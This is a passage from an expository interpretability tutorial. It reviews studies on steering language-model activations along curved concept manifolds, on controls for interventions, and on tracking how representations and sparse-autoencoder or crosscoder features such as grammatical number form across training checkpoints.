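They also used the tangent space to separate two kinds of representation. An activation points along the surface when a feature's strength varies along a line through the origin, and at right angles to the surface when the feature varies around a circle centered on the origin. They trained a 16-dimensional network both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using circles, and to reconstruct a short list of numbers, which it did using lines. Keeping only the part of each activation along the surface preserved reconstruction but reduced addition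 to chance, and keeping only the part at right angles did the opposite. The separation was much less clean in language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

### Following the curve

A straight push suits a concept whose values lie on a line. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example where it fails, a helix with activations of the form (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate is t, so a linear probe can read the concept perfectly. But pushing (0, 1, 0) along the first axis until t equals π gives (π, 1, 0), while the natural activation for π is (π, −1, 0). The probe still reads π from (π, 1, 0), although the model never produces that activation.

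In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations in a straight line with moving them along a curve. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 activations for each correct day. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's output probabilities for the seven days. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two days' averages, either on a straight line or along the first curve.

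| Concept | Correlation with output distances: along curve / straight | Departure from natural outputs: along curve / straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The departures accumulate, over the whole path, the distance between the output p and the nearest natural output q:

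−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For example, suppose steering splits the probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, while the nearest natural output gives Monday 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each. The sum is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, and the distance is 0.46.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more probable than any value of the concept, probably because training rarely exposed the later layers to activations off the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

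I find the steering results more convincing than the weekday correlation. On a perfect circle of seven days, straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.99 with distances around the rim, so curvature alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.89. Uneven spacing is one possible cause. The experiment used layer 28 of 32 and averaged activations by answer, so it shows more about how the model turns a represented answer into probabilities than about how it adds four days to Monday. Singular and plural have only two averages to connect, so the choice of path matters less.

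### Controls

Any large enough change to an activation alters the output, so every intervention needs a comparison with random changes of the same size. Ablating a random direction is usually too small a change, because the activation has only a small component along that direction to remove. A fairer control moves the activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real ablation. The comparison also needs enough random directions, since an effect larger than all of them has a p-value of 1/6 with five directions and 0.01 with 99.

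The intervention should also leave the model's other abilities unchanged. For number, we can check the model's choice of tense, its identification of the subject and its average prediction error on ordinary text. The verb probabilities can also reveal side effects. In Schiffman's example, the flip also raised the combined probability of "is" and "are" by a third, from 0.57 to 0.76. Solinsky and Pakhomov's score penalises this kind of change, as well as shifts in probability between verbs and other words. If Yu and colleagues' answer-basin hypothesis is right, a vector may change which answer the model favours without changing the concept.

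Finally, someone has to read the steered model's output. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts. At a strength of 0.3, the vectors moved 48 of 53 concepts in the intended direction in a 32-billion-parameter model. At a strength of 1.3, 94 percent of the words in the output were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Random directions did not cause this collapse, so a comparison with them would have made the effect look specific to the concept, even though the text was useless.

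### An audit of parallels with the brain

Wu and colleagues applied controls like these to four reported parallels between language models and brains. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

| Claim | Result after controls | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a concept works better in larger models | Steering worked at every size, but the increase with size was not significant | Strength, layer and output score |
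| Neurons encode the size of numbers by steadily rising or falling activity | Strong number neurons in every model, but some respond most to a middle value | How researchers select neurons |
| Separate neurons serve Chinese and English | Both halves held in only 5 of 17 models | How researchers rank neurons |
| Activations contain a linear map of the world | Held in all 17 models | No selection or intervention involved |

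In the steering test, a simple procedure with a fixed strength and layer gave effects that rose steadily from the 0.6- to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But the same nominal strength meant a push of anywhere from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore used

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

where d has length one and c is the same fraction for every model. They chose the layer and c on some concepts and tested on others. To pass, a "Paris" direction had to favour words for Paris over words for Tokyo, the "Tokyo" direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. Between 71 and 100 percent of concepts passed in each of the five smaller Qwen3 models. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

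This shows that the simple procedure is unreliable, but steering may still work better at some model sizes than at others. The interval is consistent with a moderate increase, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In a follow-up that kept the original strength and layer but used the stricter Paris–Tokyo score, the increase was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero.

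The language result changed with the ranking method. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on prediction error, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by activity, each language's result was significant in seven of nine models. This looks more like a tie than the reversal they describe.

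The world map was the most consistent finding, with probes explaining 43 to 68 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude. It supports a weaker claim than the steering result does, because it shows only that a probe can read the coordinates. To test whether a model uses the map, we could move a city's activation along the latitude direction and ask the model which of two cities is further north.

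## Measuring how a representation grows during training

A probe or an intervention measures a model at a single point in its training, so we repeat it on many checkpoints of one model to see how a representation grows. We keep the sentences, token positions, layers and number of examples fixed so that only the model changes.

### Repeating a measurement over checkpoints

For the noun example, the procedure is:

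1. Choose checkpoints at roughly equal distances on a logarithmic scale of training steps, and include the untrained model.
2. At each checkpoint, record activations for the same sentences at the subject and at the last token, in every layer.
3. Train a new probe with the same settings each time, and a control probe on random labels, using several random seeds for both.
4. Plot accuracy, selectivity and description length against the logarithm of the training step.
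5. Measure the angle between each probe's subspace and the one from the previous checkpoint.

Checkpoint spacing matters because most of the change comes early. In Pythia-410M, decoding of an upcoming verb's grammatical number improved fastest around step 300 of 143,000, so checkpoints every 1,000 steps would have missed the rise. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Subspace Chronicles* with a public set of BERT models. For many tasks, the earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already held nearly as much information as the final one, so they retrained the models from the start and saved 29 earlier checkpoints.

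They also found that the most informative layers for all nine of their linguistic tasks shifted into the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then moved up again. Someone studying only one fixed layer could mistake this movement for growth or loss of the representation.

We retrain the probe because the direction that encodes a concept can move too. Suppose making a noun plural adds (1, 0) to its activation at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at a later one. The old probe would give "key" and "keys" the same score at the later checkpoint, even though a new probe could distinguish them as easily as before. Testing an old probe on a later checkpoint is still useful for checking whether the direction has moved.

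### How far a concept subspace moves

For a concept with one direction, the angle between two checkpoints follows from the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors. For a concept with several directions, we take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans each subspace, put them in the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B, and compute

angles = arccos(singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B)

Suppose the days of the week lie in the plane of the first and second axes at one checkpoint, and in the plane of the first and third axes at the next. The singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Both planes contain the first axis, but the third axis has replaced the second.

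Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that subspaces rotated by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when probe scores rose most steeply. At the end of training, the subspaces still rotated by 5 to 20 degrees, although most scores had levelled off.

Two probes trained on different samples from the same checkpoint will also differ by some angle, so a measured angle is evidence of rotation only if it is larger than that. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which studies how concept directions turn from layer to layer, estimated that its method would report a cosine of 0.970, or 14 degrees, for a direction that did not turn. It observed an average cosine of 0.285, or 73 degrees, so the rotation was real. Compared with the 14-degree baseline, part of the 5 to 20 degrees at the end of BERT's training could be noise, although the two studies used different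 methods. For the nouns, we can measure the noise by training two probes at each checkpoint on separate halves of the training nouns.

The angles between subspaces are only meaningful within one training run. BERT models that started from different random weights had subspaces more than 80 degrees apart at the same training step, close to the angle between unrelated directions. Models with the same starting weights but slightly different training text had subspaces about 60 degrees apart.

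### What a rising probe score shows

A rising probe score shows that the labels have become easier to predict from the model's representations. The model may have learned the concept, or only something about the words that go with it.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained four kinds of probe on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. The baseline was a simple classifier that predicted the same labels using only the list of words in each sentence.

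| What the probe distinguishes | Accuracy from the word list alone | First checkpoint with probe accuracy of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Good and bad acts, depending on context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.59 | 6,000 |

The probe succeeded earlier when the labels were easier to guess from the words. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, we therefore can't tell from the order in which the probe succeeded whether the model learned simple concepts before complex ones.

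The probe for acts in context used sentence pairs that differed in mild words, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. As a separate check, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of these words. By step 9,000 it was about 82 percent accurate, up from 55 percent in the untrained model, while the word-list classifier reached only 60 percent. This rules out memorised words as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model combines words into a moral judgment. A model that had learned only that "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words would pass the same test. A probe on the activations of the single words, without their sentences, would be a better baseline.

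Grammatical number has a similar shortcut. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached 93 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but a lookup table using only the last word before the verb reached 85 percent. This is probably because every sentence contained one to four attractors, so a plural noun just before the verb tended to mean a singular subject. Balancing the second noun, as in our noun sentences, removes that clue.

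With these cautions, studies are fairly consistent about the order in which models learn different kinds of knowledge. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, acquired linguistic knowledge quickly and facts and common sense more slowly, but did not acquire reasoning abilities stably. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' models, probe scores for syntax stopped rising steeply after about 0.5 percent of training, while those for the names of people and organisations kept improving much longer. The untrained models already scored above 60 percent on two of the nine tasks, probably because the probes had memorised the models' random word vectors. A checkpoint at step 0 is therefore needed as a baseline.

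Probe accuracy levels off early in training. For morally loaded words, it was 94 percent at step 4,000 and 95 percent at step 36,000. But for parts of speech in BERT, description length kept falling after the ordinary probe score had levelled off.

Another measure, proposed by Reblitz-Richardson, is how much random noise can be added to an activation before the probe's accuracy drops below 60 percent. This critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while accuracy barely changed. But the same amount of noise distorts small activations more than large ones. After adjustment for the size of each layer's activations, the measure rose only from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent change came from the scale of the activations. A noise test is therefore worth adding only with this adjustment.

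A probe can also succeed before the model does. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks and compared probe accuracy with model accuracy at the last checkpoint before each model passed 50 percent. In the smallest model, a probe for two-digit addition was 75 percent accurate, while the model was 43 percent accurate. However, the probe predicted one character at a time, and the model had to get the whole answer right. If errors are independent, 75 percent per character gives 42 percent for a three-digit sum, which would explain the entire gap. The evidence is better for reversing a list of five digits, where the same calculation converts the probe's 83 percent to 39 percent, but the model got only 2 percent.

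### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues propose Concept Energy to measure whether training is acting on a concept at a given moment, which a probe doesn't show. It compares the concept subspace with the directions to which the model's prediction error is most sensitive.

For each next-token prediction, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation. It has one entry for each number in the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased. Averaging the gradients directly would lose information, because a push towards the plural in one sentence cancels a push towards the singular in another. They therefore average the outer product of each gradient with itself:

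G = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

N is the number of predictions, up to 8,000 here. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept subspace, the share of the squared gradient that falls inside it is

share = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G) = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, take two gradients, (3, 0) and (1, 2), and a concept that lies along the first axis. The squared lengths are 9 and 5, a total of 14. The squared parts along the first axis are 9 and 1, a total of 10, so the share is 10/14, or 0.71.

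A larger subspace captures more of the gradient by chance. A random subspace with k dimensions, in a space with d, captures k/d on average. Wang and colleagues divide by this and take the logarithm:

engagement = log₂(share / (k/d))

Each extra unit means that the share is twice as large relative to chance. They then compute the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels and subtract it:

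Concept Energy = engagement of the real probe − engagement of the control probe

Suppose the activations have 2,048 numbers, and a 4-dimensional concept subspace captures 0.0156 of the squared gradient. A random subspace of the same size would capture 4/2,048, or 0.00195. The ratio of the first share to the second is 8, so the engagement is 3. If the control has an engagement of 1, the Concept Energy is 2, meaning that the loss is four times as concentrated on the concept subspace as on the control's.

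The control is needed because a probe can pick up directions that identify individual words, and the loss may be sensitive to those directions whether or not the concept matters. Subtracting the control also makes the measure less dependent on how well the probe fits. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on 1/64 of the data, the highest engagement roughly tripled, but the highest Concept Energy typically changed by only 6 percent.

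Grammatical number is harder to measure because its probe has only one direction, and engagement varies more by chance when there are fewer directions. In Pythia-410M, the standard deviation of engagement is about 0.21 for a single random direction, compared with 0.05 for 15, so we would want to average over many control probes.

Concept Energy can be misread even when it is measured precisely. It is a share, so it can rise because the loss became less sensitive to everything else. It can also fall once the model makes few errors involving the concept, even if the model still relies on the concept. Wang and colleagues state that Concept Energy is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

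### Does the energy peak come first?

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics of word sequences, four were syntactic, such as part of speech, and three were semantic, such as the type of a named entity. From step 64 on, Concept Energy was positive in about 90 percent of measurements.

They then asked whether Concept Energy peaks before the concept becomes easy to decode. They dated decodability to the interval when selectivity rose fastest per unit of log training steps, and Concept Energy to its first clear peak. The peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. The first peak was one of three ways they tried to date Concept Energy.

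| Date of the energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

"Same" means that the two dates differ by less than half the distance between checkpoints. With the last definition, the lead mostly disappears.

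Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis is about when training first acts on a concept. That choice is reasonable, but it biases the comparison. In a series of 19 random numbers, the first local peak is among the first four numbers 87 percent of the time, while the steepest rise can come almost anywhere, so random fluctuation alone would usually put the energy event first. They ignore small peaks, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

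The results for individual concepts give some grounds for suspicion. In Pythia-410M, Concept Energy for part of speech had a single peak in every layer, which coincided with the steepest rise. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, 92 percent of layers had a single peak, which came at about two-thirds of the step number of the steepest rise. For the meaning categories of verbs, over half the layers had several peaks, and the first came at about one-sixtieth of that step number. The strength of association between neighbouring tokens doesn't fit this pattern, because it mostly had a single peak, but that peak came at about one-seventh of the step number of the steepest rise.

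Across all concepts, about 45 percent of the curves had more than one peak. Some of the extra peaks are probably real, since Concept Energy for a token's overall frequency rose again late in training, after its decodability had settled. Training may act on a concept repeatedly without the probe detecting it.

For subject-verb agreement, Concept Energy gave no earlier signal than the probe. In Pythia-410M, decodability rose fastest at about step 297 and energy first peaked at about step 357, too close together to tell which came first. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sentences rose fastest at around step 1,414. The internal change probably came before the change in behaviour, although the probe and the behavioural test used different sentences.

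### The size of the whole space

Researchers can also ask how many dimensions a model's activations occupy altogether. Principal component analysis gives the variance along each component. If pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With four equal shares, the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 2.6, because most of the variance lies along one component. Studies don't all compute it the same way, so values from different papers are hard to compare. Billa, for example, uses singular values, which correspond to standard deviations instead of variances, and that would give 3.6 for the same data.

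Spectral decay describes how quickly the variances shrink from one component to the next. If the variance of component i is roughly proportional to i^−α, then α is the rate of decay. At α = 1 the second component has half the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a quarter. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated in the first few components.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked both quantities in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They found three phases:

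- **Warm-up.** As the learning rate ramps up, the effective rank collapses and the model produces repetitive text.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold. In Pythia, the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data more closely.
- **Compression.** The effective rank falls again as variance concentrates in the leading components. In Pythia, most of the improvement on factual questions comes in this phase.

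The representations in the largest OLMo model they examined seemed to expand and compress again later in training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters, three of which started with symbolic data such as logical derivations or nested brackets. The effective rank of these models also rose and then fell. All four ended with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) within 1 percent of one another, but the one that started with logic had a markedly lower effective rank, so how well a model predicts text doesn't determine the size of the space.

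### Changes after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it a useful assistant. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of this training. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and responses. It rose again during preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

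The fall came with less varied answers. On competition mathematics problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning did better than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. A narrower range of answers would explain both results. However, the three training stages ran in a single sequence, each on different data, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the method rather than the data or the order. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as mainly correlational.

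### Why growth of the whole space says little about one concept

Grammatical number may need only one direction, so the effective rank of the whole space can double while the representation of number stays the same. A concept can also become clearer while the effective rank falls. Suppose the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, one of which encodes number, so the effective rank is 100. If the distance between singular and plural grows until that direction holds half the variance, the effective rank drops to about 20.

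The directions with the most variance also don't necessarily carry the information a task needs. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten components from Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on science questions stayed at about 84 percent. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23 percent, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

The measurement also depends on the input used to make it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained a language model further on time series, such as sequences of sensor readings. The model's effective rank fell moderately when measured on time series but sharply when measured on text.

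Billa tried to track individual abilities more closely by computing a separate effective rank for each task's prompts, including agreement sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". In three Pythia models, the rank fell by 50 to 90 percent within the first 256 steps for every task, then partly recovered. In the small transformers, the lowest rank was about 2 for modular arithmetic at every model size but rose with size for multiplication, a difference that an average over all text would hide.

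Billa also reports that the collapse came before the ability for every hard task. This order was almost guaranteed, because the collapse comes within roughly the first 1,000 steps for all tasks, and a hard task is by definition one that the model learns later. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse did not predict which one the model would learn first. For agreement and the other easy tasks in Pythia, the collapse did not come before the ability.

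Even when we compute effective rank only on agreement sentences, it reflects everything that varies between them, such as the choice of noun, as well as number. A more direct measure is to subtract each singular noun's activation from its plural's and compute the effective rank of the differences. We should not subtract the average difference first, because that would remove the plural direction the nouns share. An effective rank near 1 would mean that all nouns change in nearly the same way. If it rises between checkpoints, either the plural is spreading over several directions or the differences have become noisier, and we can use new nouns to test which.

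## Following single features from checkpoint to checkpoint

The simplest way to follow a model's features through training is to train a sparse autoencoder on the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints, but the result is ambiguous. Like a probe carried over from another checkpoint, the autoencoder can miss a concept whose direction has changed. Its plural feature may then stay at zero when an earlier checkpoint processes the word "keys", just as it would if that checkpoint did not represent the plural.

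### One dictionary for the whole of training

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used this plan to find when academic subjects appeared in Pythia-12B. They recorded the last token's activation for 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions and trained a dictionary on the activations from the final checkpoint. Exactly one of the dictionary's 512 entries was active for each question, and 211 entries were active at least once. A language model described the entries, and the researchers kept an entry only if its description fit all five test questions that activated it and at most one of five that didn't. They then matched the descriptions to nine subjects, such as physics and history, and applied the dictionary to 25 checkpoints.

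Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99 percent. The final share was bound to be high because the dictionary came from the final checkpoint.

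The dip makes it hard to treat the count as a measure of what the model knows, because the model would have had to lose nearly a third of the concepts and then regain them. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the features may have reorganised, or that training was temporarily less effective. Reorganisation seems more plausible, but if it can make concepts seem to vanish at step 30,000, then concepts that seem absent at step 1,000 may already be present too.

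Their comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. Features from dictionaries trained on layers 10 and 15 fired mostly near those layers, while features from the earliest layers stopped firing in the middle of the network and fired again at the end. A model is unlikely to lose the subject of a question for thirty layers and then recover it, so the way it encodes the subject probably changed.

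Allowing only one active entry also makes gradual changes look sudden. For example, a dictionary might have a physics entry along (1, 0) and a history entry along (0, 1), where only the entry with the larger dot product is active. At one checkpoint, physics questions have the activation (3.6, 1.4) and history questions (2.6, 2.4). Both activate the physics entry, so history counts as absent. If every activation then shifts by (−0.2, 0.2), history questions move to (2.4, 2.6) and activate the history entry. The share of active concepts goes from half to all, although the history activation minus the physics activation is (−1, 1) at both checkpoints.

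The order in which subjects appeared is even weaker evidence, because the subjects share entries. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000. But the entry labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts" counts towards all five early subjects and none of the four late ones, so early activity in that entry alone would have been enough to separate the two groups. History has only three entries, including "Comparative Analysis", and all three also count towards economics and philosophy.

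Sawmya and colleagues also applied the dictionary to finished Pythia models of ten sizes. Activations in the smaller models have fewer numbers, so for each model m they found the rotation W that minimises

‖X_m W − X_12B‖

where each row of X is the activation for one question. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5 percent of the concepts. Between 160 and 410 million parameters the share rose by 92.9 points, to about 95 percent, and it stayed high in all larger models. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this as the capacity a model needs to store the concepts.

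The quality of the rotation could also explain why the concepts appeared only in larger models. A rotation can't change the angles between questions, so it works only if the smaller model already arranges the questions much as the largest one does. The correlation between a smaller model's angles and the largest model's (measured as cosines) was 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, where the concepts appeared. A small model could therefore separate the subjects well in a different arrangement and still score near zero.

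The experiment supports the more modest claim that the activations for these questions became much more like those of the finished 12-billion-parameter model between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and between 160 and 410 million parameters. Testing whether the subjects were missing from earlier checkpoints and smaller models would require a new probe or dictionary for each checkpoint and size.

### How a crosscoder works

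Training a separate dictionary at every checkpoint would avoid this ambiguity, but then we wouldn't know which entry in one corresponds to which entry in another. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints together. It takes the activations h(t) that all the checkpoints t compute for the same token and turns them into a single list of feature strengths,

fᵢ = max(0, Σₜ eᵢ(t) · h(t) + bᵢ)

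From this shared list it rebuilds each checkpoint's activation, using a separate set of directions for each:

ĥ(t) = c(t) + f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + … + f_m d_m(t)

Training minimises the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty, both summed over the checkpoints:

Σₜ ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ(t)‖

A feature has one strength for each token but a different direction, and a different length ‖dᵢ(t)‖, at each checkpoint. This length is the feature's decoder norm. If the model doesn't yet encode the feature at some checkpoint, any direction there would add an error to the reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training shrinks the norm towards zero. In an ideal crosscoder, the plural feature would therefore look different in each of these cases:

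| The plural at the early checkpoint | Early direction | Late direction | Decoder norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded as in the finished model | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Encoded in another direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Missing | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 |

### When features form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. Although each crosscoder used one dictionary for all its checkpoints, it reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as a separate autoencoder did.

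Some features were already present in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These resemble the features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, though this estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. Both the probe and Concept Energy detected agreement somewhat earlier in Pythia-410M, around steps 300 to 360. The models and layers differ, which may explain the gap, but a probe may also be able to combine many word-specific signals before a single feature covers them all.

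Features tended to last once they formed. In Pythia-160M, most new features had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and met this standard was present at nearly every later checkpoint, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come at or after that step.

The new features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions just after it. They then turned more slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. We should expect part of the early turn from features that were only just forming, because a decoder vector close to zero has no meaningful direction. If a feature was clearly present both before and after step 1,000, the turn would mean that a dictionary from the final checkpoint couldn't be used to find it before that step.

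Ge and colleagues checked whether decoder norms measure a feature's presence. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from that checkpoint's activation alone whether a feature was active. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so the probe tended to be more accurate for features with longer decoder vectors. But because the method scales every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, a norm also depends on everything else in the activation. In an untrained GPT-2, the vectors that mark each token's position are so large that they make the norms of other features look small.

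Features that peaked later were also somewhat more complex. Claude Sonnet 4 read the ten passages that most activated each of 100 new features and rated the feature's complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated weakly with the step at which the feature peaked (0.309), and the peak step accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

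In Pythia-6.9B, the order was clearer for types of feature that simple rules can identify. Features that depend on the preceding token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "blue lamp" has already occurred in a text, an induction feature fires on the next "blue" and helps predict "lamp". This order fits earlier research, which found that induction relies on information about preceding tokens.

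The loss falls fast before step 1,000, even if few features form in that period. Ge and colleagues found that during those steps the model was mostly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only these frequencies.

They also estimated how much of the activation space the features fill. Feature i takes up

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

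dimensions, where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. For the three arrows at 120 degrees used earlier to illustrate superposition, each D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67, and the total is 2, the dimension of the plane. In Pythia-160M, the total first fell, then rose from around step 1,000 to about 70 percent of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones. The total also depends on the size of the crosscoder, and it was a smaller share in Pythia-6.9B, where the dictionary had only 32,768 features.

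The turning point near step 1,000 also appeared in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. It didn't depend on which text was used to train the crosscoder or whether it used 16 or 32 checkpoints.

### The features behind agreement

Ge and colleagues also traced the features that Pythia-160M uses in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". They ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, averaged over all checkpoints. Two features for plural nouns formed first, one of them specific to plural subjects. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, formed later, and three of these had the largest effect at different points in training. At every stage, removing a few tens of features ruined agreement and keeping only those features largely preserved it, while random features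 had far less effect. Much of the later growth was therefore in features that help the model apply the plural across intervening words.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features each on two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose the checkpoints by looking for changes in agreement accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations.

| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens of training text | Agreement accuracy |
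|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | From about 50% to over 90% between the first and third |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Rises in stages and mostly levels off after 33 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Jumps by 6 billion and levels off after 55 billion |

In Pythia, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens correspond to about steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of Ge and colleagues' turning point.

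A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not that the model uses it for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated the indirect effect of setting each feature to zero, and divided it among the checkpoints. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint t is

|IE(t)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

If a feature's effects are 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15, they add up to 0.50 and the shares are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Those are the shares of a Pythia feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Here are some others:

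| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, like "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word fragments, and later on features for whole classes of words. The shift continued after accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens. Many of the most important features were the same at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of those checkpoints. In OLMo, features kept appearing up to 3 trillion tokens, including one for plural nouns that name jobs or skills.

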